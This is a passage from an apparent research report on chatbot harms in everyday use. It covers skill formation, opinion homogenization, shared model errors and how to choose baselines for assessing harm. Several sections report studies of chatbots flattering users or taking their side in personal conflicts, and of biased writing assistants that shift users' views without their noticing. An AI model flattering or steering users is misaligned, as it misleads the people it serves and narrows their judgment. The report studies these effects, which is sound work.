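Researchers therefore detected no harm to the average user in these trials within three months. But an average can hide a minority who become dependent, and none of the trials was large enough to provide much evidence about an outcome that affects one person in a hundred.

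### Learning and forgetting with AI help

People can also rely on AI for work rather than company. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. This group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, they averaged 50% and the others 67%. According to Anthropic, the gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

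How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use from screen recordings. In three, programmers kept thinking about the problem, for instance by asking only conceptual questions or asking for explanations of the code, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, programmers left the writing or debugging to the assistant, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. These figures are suggestive at best, because each pattern included few people and participants chose how to use the assistant.

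Larger experiments found a similar split. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, provided some of them with GPT-5, and then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the GPT-5 group solved 57% of the last problems and the group without it solved 74%, but the way the researchers screened the groups probably exaggerated the gap. The second experiment had 585 people and a fairer screen, and the figures were 71% and 77%. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The AI group also skipped more of the final problems in the first experiment, but in the second the difference was smaller and could have been chance.

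KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* describes a high-school mathematics trial in which pupils with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without it, but scored 17% worse on the test. A version that gave hints and withheld answers raised practice scores by 127% and left test scores unchanged. Pupils can therefore keep their ability if the tool makes them work out the answers themselves, but even this version taught them no more than ordinary practice did.

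None of these experiments shows that anyone lost a skill. The programmers and pupils learned less of something new. The adults doing fractions spent about 15 minutes on the whole experiment and presumably still knew how to do them. They may have been less practised by the end, or annoyed that the help had gone, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

The best evidence of an established skill declining comes from medicine. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, describes a study at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help experienced doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations performed without AI, doctors found adenomas 28.4% of the time before the centres adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a publisher of medical news. This is a fall of 6 percentage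 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study compared two periods and was not a randomized trial, so patients or working conditions may also have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a medical editorial on a different study, called that study's results a "reassuring signal". AI may weaken or improve a doctor's skills depending on how the doctor uses it.

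Few studies track skill over longer periods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI help improved more slowly, unless they were on the rosters of elite competitions. Among recent entrants who reached one of those competitions, those who shifted more towards AI-style practice did better when AI was banned. Strong programmers may use AI to practise harder, or they may be strong enough that it doesn't matter.

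Company records could cover far more people, but they mostly show what users produce with AI, and a programmer who is learning can produce the same code as one who is not. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes this point but does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### When losing a skill is a harm

People who do arithmetic on a calculator get worse at long division, and few of them mind. One view is that a skill is a means to an end, so if a tool does the job better and is always available, practising without it wastes time, and a test that takes the tool away measures a situation that will never arise.

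The argument is sound for many skills, but it requires the tool to be available when people need it. The Polish doctors found adenomas in about 28% of patients before AI was introduced and in about 22% without it afterwards. If they found adenomas in 32% of patients with the AI on, and it were on for a share *p* of examinations, the overall rate would be 22 + 10*p* percent. This exceeds the old 28% only when *p* is above 0.6. A hospital that used the AI for nine patients in ten would have a higher detection rate than before despite the loss of skill, while one that used it for half of them would have a lower rate.

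The tool's mistakes also have to be rare or easy to notice. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested debugging, code reading and concepts rather than code writing, partly because people need these skills to check AI-written code. A programmer can look up a forgotten command, but one who cannot tell that code is wrong will not know to look anything up. This matters less often as models make fewer errors, though the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

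Some abilities are worth having for their own sake, and some cannot be handed over. A chatbot can draft a woman's apology to her sister, but she will have to respond without its help when her sister raises the subject again in person. The chatbot might also have taught her something, as a good counsellor would, if it had asked her how the quarrel looked from her sister's side.

People can use a chatbot for advice without giving up their own judgment. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI when it came with poor reasons. This tendency protects users from bad arguments more than from pleasant ones. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated flattering advice as higher in quality, so someone who checks every reply carefully could still come to depend on a chatbot that usually takes their side.

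## Homogenized opinion and expression

Unlike dependence and lost skills, which harm particular people, homogenization can do damage without harming any individual user. If a million people take their advice from one chatbot, each may be as well advised as before, but the advice they get overall becomes less varied.

The unit of analysis is therefore which opinions or ideas exist in a population and how many people hold each. A 2026 opinion paper led by Zhivar Sourati, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argues that a mix of viewpoints helps groups solve problems and adapt to change, according to The Brighter Side of News' *AI chatbots are standardizing how people speak, write, and think*. If so, a narrower range of views harms everyone a little, including people who never use a chatbot.

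### Measuring variety

One simple measure of variety is the chance that two people picked at random hold different views. Suppose that 40% of people think you should talk to a friend who lets you down, 30% would let it go, 20% would keep some distance and 10% would end the friendship. The chance that two people agree is the sum of the squared shares, so the chance that they differ is

1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.70

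Now suppose that some people, drawn equally from all four camps, ask a chatbot and adopt its answer. The result depends on how many do so and on which answer the chatbot gives.

| Situation | Talk | Let it go | Keep distance | End it | Chance that two people differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 30% adopt "talk" | 58% | 21% | 14% | 7% | 60% |
| 70% adopt "talk" | 82% | 9% | 6% | 3% | 32% |
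| 30% adopt "end it" | 28% | 21% | 14% | 37% | 72% |
| 70% adopt "end it" | 12% | 9% | 6% | 73% | 44% |

If the chatbot repeats the most popular view, variety of opinion falls from the start. If it recommends a rare view, variety rises slightly at first and falls only when that view comes to dominate. A chatbot used by a minority can therefore greatly change what people think without making them think more alike.

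Many opinions differ by degree, as do essays. To measure diversity in these cases, researchers use the average distance between two randomly chosen people or texts, called *Rao's quadratic entropy*. For texts, they usually have a model convert each one into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculate the *cosine similarity* of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

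### Where similar answers come from

Companies train their chatbots on overlapping collections of internet text, some of it written by other models. Training on human preferences can then narrow the range of answers further. If 60% of raters prefer blunt advice and 40% prefer gentle advice, a model that learns only which answer most raters prefer will give blunt advice every time.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found signs of this second problem. They collected 31,250 human judgments of replies to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. The reward models that developers use in training matched the average human rating less well when the replies were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. A model trained on these reward models' scores may learn to favour one of several equally good answers.

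When one model serves many users, its tendencies affect all of them. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times per model, with settings that allow plenty of randomness. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 replies to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Switching to a different company's chatbot may not help much, because the average similarity between the replies of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a range of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the cause is shared data or training on other models' output, but they could not confirm this because companies keep their training methods secret.

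These scores exaggerate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two replies to the same request share a topic and a format, whoever wrote them. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of replies that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs of replies to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

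Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and seemed to settle on two, a river and a weaver. When they used an AI model to label what each reply compared time to, 90.2% of the replies that Jiang and colleagues shared with them used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. In a new test of 15 models, 85.1% of the replies that offered a single metaphor used a river, so two such replies picked at random would both use a river about 72% of the time.

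That is little variety, but people may not show any more. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and neither team measured how often people choose it. Prompting can also reduce the repetition somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the obvious answer, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the team did not check whether the new metaphors were any good.

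### Better stories that are more alike

Similar replies narrow human expression only if people use them. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this by asking 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone or with the option of getting one story idea, or up to five, from GPT-4. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

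Raters judged stories by writers who could get up to five AI ideas 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful (which included how publishable they seemed) than stories people wrote alone. Less creative writers gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing. But stories in both AI groups were more similar to the average of the other stories in their group. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 points with up to five. Similarity scores for stories written alone spanned 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range.

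A reader who sees one story at a time cannot notice this. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the AI, but the collection as a whole gets narrower when everyone uses it. However, the writers in their experiment who asked for help on a topic all got ideas from the same model in response to the same fixed request, whereas real users ask in their own words and argue with the answers.

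Later experiments mostly also find that AI use increases similarity. A meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase, according to Lee's Korean article *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (2026). *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cautions that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) suggests that ideas from a range of AI characters would lessen the effect that Doshi and Hauser found.

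Individual texts can also become more varied while the collection as a whole becomes less varied. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, stories drew on an average of 4.07 genres when the AI did most of the creative work and 3.45 when people wrote alone. But the AI-led stories drew less on personal experience, which only the writer could supply, and more on popular genres such as fantasy and science fiction.

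The evidence from outside the laboratory is about word use. Lee cites a 2026 study by Juzek of news articles in 34 languages, which tracked 20 words that AI models overuse. Their frequency rose in 26 of the languages, with an average increase of 15.1%. Journalists may be using AI or picking up its vocabulary, but the change in word use does not show that their opinions have changed.

### From wording to opinion

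People who write with an AI may adopt its views along with its phrases. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this happens. Writers read the AI's suggestion, judge it and build on it instead of searching their memory for something to say. As a result, the AI's suggestions determine which ideas they consider.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave some of their 1,506 participants a writing assistant that favoured one side of the question of whether social media is good for society. The assistant changed both what these participants wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

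Some of the same researchers later tested the effect on more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, in which an autocomplete tool suggested text favoring one side while participants wrote a short essay. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of them. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Showing people the same arguments as ordinary text had a weaker effect, and warning them about the bias did not help.

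An average shift of this kind doesn't show that people came to think more alike. Suppose five people rate a policy 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the AI argues for 5. If the first four each move up by half a point, the gaps between them stay the same, and only their gaps to the fifth person narrow. If everyone moves a fifth of the way towards the AI's position, they end at 1.8, 2.6, 3.4, 4.2 and 5, and every gap shrinks by a fifth. The average shift is 0.4 points in both cases. Measuring homogenization requires comparing the spread of opinions before and after, as well as the average.

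A shift in average opinion can matter even if opinions remain as varied as before, since a small shift can decide a close election. It can also reach people who don't use AI. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models an AI that alters the messages people exchange. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each person's opinion is one quarter their own starting view and three quarters the average of what others tell them, and AI editing tilts each message by 0.2 points. The tilt first moves everyone by 0.15 points. They then pass on their changed opinions, which moves everyone by another 0.11, and the total eventually approaches 0.6, three times the original tilt. Because everyone moves by the same amount, the tilt itself doesn't change the spread of opinions.

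Researchers deliberately biased the writing assistants in these experiments. Studies of more ordinary conversations have found mixed results. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared the effects of six language models with those of deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of the public meets to discuss an issue. After talking to a model about American politics, 44.0% of participants said it had changed their views, and the average change was 0.94 points on a scale of 0 to 10. But the gap between the parties' supporters stayed the same, whereas it had narrowed in the deliberative polls.

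In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who discussed an issue with a chatbot changed their opinions by only 0.12 points more than people who read fixed statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's position changed more, shifting considerably towards the views of the people it talked to.

Sycophancy may protect variety of opinion, because a chatbot that agrees with each user leaves a divided population divided, or even hardens the division. A chatbot that gives everyone the same well-argued answer pulls people together, so reducing sycophancy could make opinions more homogeneous. In a quarrel between friends, though, a sycophantic chatbot keeps their opinions apart by telling both they were right, while also giving everyone the same kind of advice.

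AI help can also make people's writing more neutral than their opinions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a user study in which participants who relied heavily on a model to write an essay were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral on the question than people who wrote without one. The comparison involved only about 70 people, and an AI judged which essays were neutral. If the effect is real, readers of such essays would underestimate how much people disagree, even if nobody had changed their mind.

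### Errors that everyone shares

Homogenization is most clearly harmful when the common answer is wrong. Suppose you ask three friends whether you owe someone an apology and follow the majority. If each friend is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A chatbot that is right 85% of the time is a better adviser than any one friend. But if all three friends repeat its answer, the majority is right only 85% of the time. To improve on the original majority, the chatbot has to be right more than 89.6% of the time, not just more often than a single friend.

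Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved a similar result for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm. In their model, companies rank job applicants with either a shared algorithm or their own independent evaluators. Even when the algorithm is more accurate, so that each company does better by choosing it, the companies together can make worse hires than if they had all used the less accurate evaluators. This happens because a second company that uses the shared ranking repeats the first company's mistakes instead of adding new information from its own evaluator. The loss can occur even when the algorithm works normally and nothing unusual happens.

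Shared errors also concentrate harm on the same people. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of the same 1,000 good applicants. They make 1,000 wrong rejections in total, whether they decide separately or use one model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so probably nobody is rejected by all of them. If they share a model, all five reject the same 200 people. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so auditing employers one at a time would not reveal the difference.

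In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) asked whether shared components cause *outcome homogenization*, in which different systems fail the same people. They found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems built on the same *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

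Using different companies' models may not prevent this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that language models tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers warn that applicants could be systematically screened out, and that a model used to grade other models may rate them too highly because it shares their errors. The second warning also applies to safety research such as Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, in which one Claude model judged the replies of others.

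Some theorists think the danger is overstated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and argues that it can both reduce and increase their control over their prospects. Someone facing a single algorithm has fewer other places to try, but can learn what it rewards. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in its model of a hiring market, monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. A minority could still be seriously harmed, because total welfare may barely fall if the jobs that 200 people lose go to 200 others who are nearly as good.

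Advice differs from hiring in that a chatbot can't exclude anyone, and a user who doubts its answer can still ask a friend. The theory therefore applies to advice only to the extent that people accept what the chatbot tells them.

### When convergence is not a loss

People often converge because they have learned something. If a chatbot persuades people to replace a useless remedy with one that works, they are better off, but the measure shows only that two of them are less likely to differ. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a less clear case, a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI analysis. Their play improved, and they converged on similar opening moves. Some may have dropped bad openings, while others may have given up openings that were just as good but less well covered by the software.

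An assessor can reduce this problem by measuring variety only on questions without a single right answer, as Jiang and colleagues did with open-ended requests. Some disagreement is useful even on factual questions when the accepted answer might be wrong, but then the assessor has to judge how likely an error is.

Convergence can also moderate people. In the simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a language model instructed to be neutral weakened echo chambers and drew groups of like-minded people back from extreme positions. Whether that is good depends on the position. Most people would welcome weaker belief in a conspiracy theory, but early opponents of slavery also held a view that most of their contemporaries considered extreme.

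Chatbots are a new problem only if they narrow opinion more than television and search engines did. There is some evidence that they narrow the information people receive. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that chatbots expose people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search does.

A comparison with people who don't use AI would be more informative, but it is getting harder to make. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human-written metaphors in a small crowdsourced pilot with three prompts. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and did not use them as a baseline.

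## Choosing a baseline

An attacker who wants to build a weapon has the same goal with or without the model, so the natural baseline is how well he would do without it. OpenAI defines this baseline as what he could do with the tools available in 2021.

A woman who turns to a chatbot after falling out with a friend has no plan like a malicious actor's. Without the chatbot, she might phone her sister, read an advice column, see a counsellor, or go to bed and feel differently in the morning. The harm an assessor attributes to the chatbot depends on which of these alternatives is used as the baseline.

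### Seven comparisons

Suppose that 12 in every 1,000 quarrels end in a lasting break when people ask the chatbot about them. The table compares this rate with seven others, all invented.

| Compared with | Question it answers | Breaks per 1,000 quarrels | Chatbot's effect per million quarrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice at all | Is asking the chatbot better than keeping the quarrel to yourself? | 13 | 1,000 fewer breaks |
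| A search engine | Does the chatbot add anything to the tools people already had? | 12 | No difference |
| A friend | Do people lose by asking it instead of someone who knows them? | 9 | 3,000 more |
| A professional | How far does it fall short of expert help? | 6 | 6,000 more |
| The previous model | Did the latest update make things better or worse? | 14 | 2,000 fewer |
| A rival's model | Would users be safer with another company's product? | 11 | 1,000 more |
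| The best design the developer could have shipped | How much of the harm could the developer have avoided? | 8 | 4,000 more |

The same chatbot prevents 2,000 breaks or causes 6,000. Its maker could truthfully advertise the first figure while a critic truthfully cited the second.

To estimate the harm chatbots have done so far, an assessor needs to know what their users would otherwise have done, which usually varies among users. If three quarters would have asked a friend and the rest nobody, the baseline is 10 breaks per 1,000 and the excess is 2,000 per million, as in the original example. Comparing chatbots with professionals would exaggerate this harm, because few people take a quarrel to a counsellor, but it is a fair standard for a product sold as therapy.

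When judging the developer, comparing a chatbot with the best available design matters more than comparing it with no chatbot, because a chatbot can be better than nothing and still do damage that its developer could easily have prevented.

Search engines are a natural baseline for assessing weapons risk, and the Frontier Model Forum gives them as an example of an existing tool. They are a worse baseline for advice than they used to be, because many searches now return an answer written by AI.

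Other models are the easiest baseline, because a researcher can send them all the same prompts. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the least sycophantic of the models tested, and several others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, validated users more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work. This ranking helps someone choose a chatbot, but even the least sycophantic model may still flatter people more than a friend would.

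An ordinary chatbot also makes a poor neutral control. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a default assistant with no instruction to flatter agreed with users 72% to 80% of the time. On tests of social sycophancy, it validated users in 78% of replies, while a version set up to be objective did so in 50%. A study comparing a flattering chatbot with the default one would therefore show only a small difference. The objective version is a rough guide to what a developer could ship, although it might be worse in other ways.

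### Who the humans were

Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots with people, and their results depend heavily on which people serve as the baseline. The human baseline for the Reddit posts was 0% because the study chose posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong. The models sided with 51% of these writers, but a model answering at random would have sided with about half. To tell flattery from guesswork, an assessor would also need to know how often the models side with writers whom readers had judged to be in the right.

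The 39% baseline for general advice also comes mostly from Reddit. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 2,988 of the 3,027 human answers were highly rated Reddit comments, and the other 39 came from professional columnists. People who answer strangers on a forum have no friendship to protect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that arguing is the norm on Reddit, which would make any polite adviser look sycophantic.

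Maier and colleagues therefore set up live conversations. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The chatbot affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of chats and the human advisers in 47%, so there was still a gap of 40 percentage points when the humans were strangers in a private chat rather than Reddit commenters. This study and the Reddit one are not strictly comparable, because Maier and colleagues also counted implicit affirmation, and giving money away is less contentious than a quarrel.

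The group with no adviser helped to test the separate question of whether flattery did any harm. People who had talked to the chatbot gave £25.80 on average, those who had talked to a person gave £28.30, and those with no advice gave £30.40. These differences could easily be due to chance. The trial is only weak evidence that the chatbot had no effect, but it shows that a large gap in flattery need not produce a large gap in behaviour. The human baseline was also imperfect, because only 64% of the people talking to a human believed that they were.

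The gap between models and humans also depends on which replies are counted. Cheng and colleagues left out replies that took no clear side, because human annotators could not reliably distinguish implicit endorsement from neutrality. This removed 68% of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's. If all replies count, the figures in the preprint imply that people explicitly endorsed the asker in about 12% of answers and the models in about 25%. The gap falls from 48 percentage points to about 13, though the models still endorse the asker about twice as often. Two of the eleven models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, do so no more often than humans.

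Cheng and colleagues' experiments on users had no neutral condition. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot that gave several perspectives without taking sides. In one of their studies, 1,099 people considered conflict scenarios. A single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who measured how strongly people felt they were in the right and whether they would make amends. But it is consistent with part of their effect having come from the criticism in the comparison group.

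In a letter to *Science*, quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, where people also flatter each other. In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They defended their own baseline by saying that many users expect an objective outsider. They also said that nobody yet knows whether advice from people close to the user would differ more or less from the chatbot's.

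*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes ELEPHANT, a set of sycophancy tests. One of them needs no human comparison group, because the model is given the same conflict from each side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong has contradicted itself, except perhaps where the quarrel was a misunderstanding and nobody was at fault. The test can show that a model favours whoever is asking, but not whether a friend would do the same.

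### Excess risk and who uses chatbots

The choice of baseline also changes what prevalence figures mean. By OpenAI's estimate, for example, 0.15% of 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, show signs of suicidal planning. Now suppose, as an invented figure, that 0.13% of similar people who don't use the chatbot have the condition in question. Then

excess risk = 0.15% − 0.13% = 0.02%

and 0.02% of 800 million is 160,000 people, not 1.2 million. The other 1,040,000 would have had the condition anyway.

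This result is very sensitive to the baseline. Each hundredth of a percentage point changes the estimate by 80,000 people, so a baseline of 0.14% would halve the excess and one of 0.16% would mean that the chatbot had prevented 80,000 cases. A randomized trial would need about 550,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.13% and 0.15%.

Researchers could instead compare existing users with non-users, but "similar" non-users are hard to find, because people in distress may seek out chatbots. Suppose that 2.1% of people in a personal crisis have the condition, and 0.1% of everyone else, and that the chatbot has no effect on either group. If 2.5% of users are in a crisis but only 1.5% of non-users are, the rates are

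- users: 2.5% × 2.1% + 97.5% × 0.1% = 0.15%
- non-users: 1.5% × 2.1% + 98.5% × 0.1% = 0.13%

These are the same rates as in the example above, but the chatbot caused none of the 160,000 cases. Conversely, a harmful chatbot may seem safe if people in the worst distress stop using their phones, because the users will then look healthier than the non-users.

Researchers can try to remove this *self-selection* by comparing users and non-users who were equally distressed beforehand. They have to measure the distress before people start using the chatbot, because matching people on distress measured afterwards would hide distress that the chatbot caused. As chatbots spread, the remaining non-users become a more unusual group, perhaps people who dislike technology or have little access to it.

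Studies that recruit only users can't provide a baseline of non-use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 active users of Character.AI, so it can compare different kinds of use but not use with non-use. Only 237 of them shared their chat histories, which introduced self-selection a second time, so the researchers applied a statistical correction for possible differences between those who shared and those who didn't.

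Random assignment solves the problem but creates another, since many of the people assigned to a chatbot would never have chosen it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial in which some participants had to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT. Emotional support made up 43.1% of their conversations, compared with 9.6% among participants who could talk about anything. The support was better only when people had chosen it. The average effect on everyone assigned to a chatbot may therefore be a poor estimate of how much it helps or harms people who seek one out in a crisis.

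A developer could get closer by randomizing among people who already use its product, for example by giving a random half of them a less agreeable version. That would measure the design's effect on people who chose the chatbot, but not what would have happened to them without any chatbot.

### Fixed and marginal baselines

A developer that compares its model with earlier technology must also decide whether to update the baseline as technology changes. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a *fixed* historical baseline, which the developer sets at one date and never adjusts, from a *marginal* one, which measures what a new model adds to what is already available.

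In June 2025 the Forum found its members using both fixed and current baselines. Anthropic compared its models, without safeguards, with a fixed 2023 baseline. Microsoft and Amazon looked at what a model added to current tools, and Microsoft counted open-weight models, which anyone can download, among those tools. Meta asked whether a model made possible something that people could not do with existing resources, including other companies' models. OpenAI's framework let it adjust its safeguards if another company released a similar system without comparable protections, but only if OpenAI confirmed that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, publicly acknowledged the change and remained more protective than the other company.

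The weakness of a marginal baseline is *risk creep*, in which small increases in risk each pass the test but add up. Suppose a company releases a new model whenever it causes at most 0.5 more lasting breaks per 1,000 quarrels than the model before it. If the rate starts at 10 per 1,000, eight releases could each add 0.5 and pass the test, raising the rate to 14. The same thing can happen across an industry if each company compares itself with its rivals. The Forum points out that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone.

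A fixed baseline would reveal the drift at the second or third release, depending on how much excess the company allowed. The Forum mainly objects that a fixed baseline could disadvantage a careful developer whose competitors continue anyway. It also doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI.

That second objection is more serious for ordinary use than for weapons. The pandemic was still keeping many people apart in 2021, so a chatbot that made its users lonely might look harmless compared with that year. The conditions of 2021 are also harder to reproduce for ordinary use. Testers can limit a novice to the tools of 2021, but they can't give people friends who have never asked a chatbot what to say. An assessor who wants a fixed baseline for advice would have to record how people advise each other without AI, and do it soon.

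Comparing a model with its predecessor can mislead even when the new model is better. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds. But if the older model had flattered people in 60% of conversations and the new one did so in 20%, the new one would still be worse than a friend who did so in 10%.

### Setting benefits against harms

Excess risk can be negative, so the same calculation can show a net reduction in harm. Suppose that among a million users, a chatbot prevents 500 episodes of depression and causes 200. Compared with no chatbot, the net effect is 300 fewer episodes, so the product appears beneficial.

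However, the 200 people it harmed are not the people it helped, and nobody asked them to accept harm for others' benefit. A net figure also hides whether the harm was necessary. If a less flattering version would have prevented 450 episodes and caused 50, the company could have achieved a larger net benefit of 400 while harming 150 fewer people. In that case, the benefits justify offering the chatbot but not the design the company chose.

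There is some evidence of real benefits to include in such a sum, such as the student trials of mental-health chatbots, but their size again depends on the comparison. Cachia and colleagues distinguish *boosting*, where users' well-being rises, from *buffering*, where it holds steady while a control group's declines. If students start a term at 6 out of 10, and those with an app are still at 6 at the end while the others have fallen to 5.5, a survey of only the app's users would show no benefit, but comparing them with the control group would show a benefit of half a point.

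The control group's activity also matters. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group chatted with the chatbot Replika and the other played word games such as Wordle. This design separates the effect of the chatbot from the effect of having a small daily task, which a waiting-list control cannot do.

People can feel better during a conversation without being better off. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or use none. Users of the flattering chatbot felt more understood by it than users of the neutral one did, and the feeling grew. They did not feel more understood by other people, and they rated their satisfaction with their real social lives slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They spent as much time with others as before. An assessor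 would record a benefit if they counted only the users' reports after each session, but a harm if they counted only social satisfaction. Since both effects fall on the same people, subtracting the harm from the benefit is easier to defend here than in the depression example, but someone still has to decide how much each is worth.

One way to choose a baseline is to ask which style users prefer. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. Their choice is evidence of a benefit to them, but it doesn't account for the friend on the other side of the quarrel, who bears some of the harm and had no say.

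Drug regulators routinely weigh benefits against harms. They approve chemotherapy that makes many patients ill because untreated cancer is worse. Thalidomide, which caused many birth defects, is now an approved treatment for a blood cancer, under strict rules to prevent exposure during pregnancy. This approach works because the patient who takes the risk usually gets the benefit, and because regulators can limit a drug to people who stand to gain from it. A general-purpose chatbot, by contrast, has no prescription and no list of people who should avoid it. Drug trials also measure benefits and harms against a stated comparison, often a placebo or the best existing treatment.

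Threat models for weapons mostly measure harm. In Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a risk threshold combines the likelihood of harm with its size and has no term for benefits. An attack has no benefits, but the abilities that would help someone build a weapon also have legitimate uses. The Forum acknowledges that the biological skill that speeds up drug discovery could also make weapons easier to build. Developers account for these legitimate uses when they choose safeguards, which can be narrow enough that most other users lose little.

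The same sycophantic reply often comforts one person and harms another whose situation differs in ways the chatbot can't see. Meng warned that reducing sycophancy could also make chatbots seem less empathetic and less usable. Developers therefore have to weigh benefits when they assess sycophancy, though they can leave benefits out when they assess weapons risks. The Forum says developers alone shouldn't decide which trade-offs are acceptable.

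## Setting a threshold

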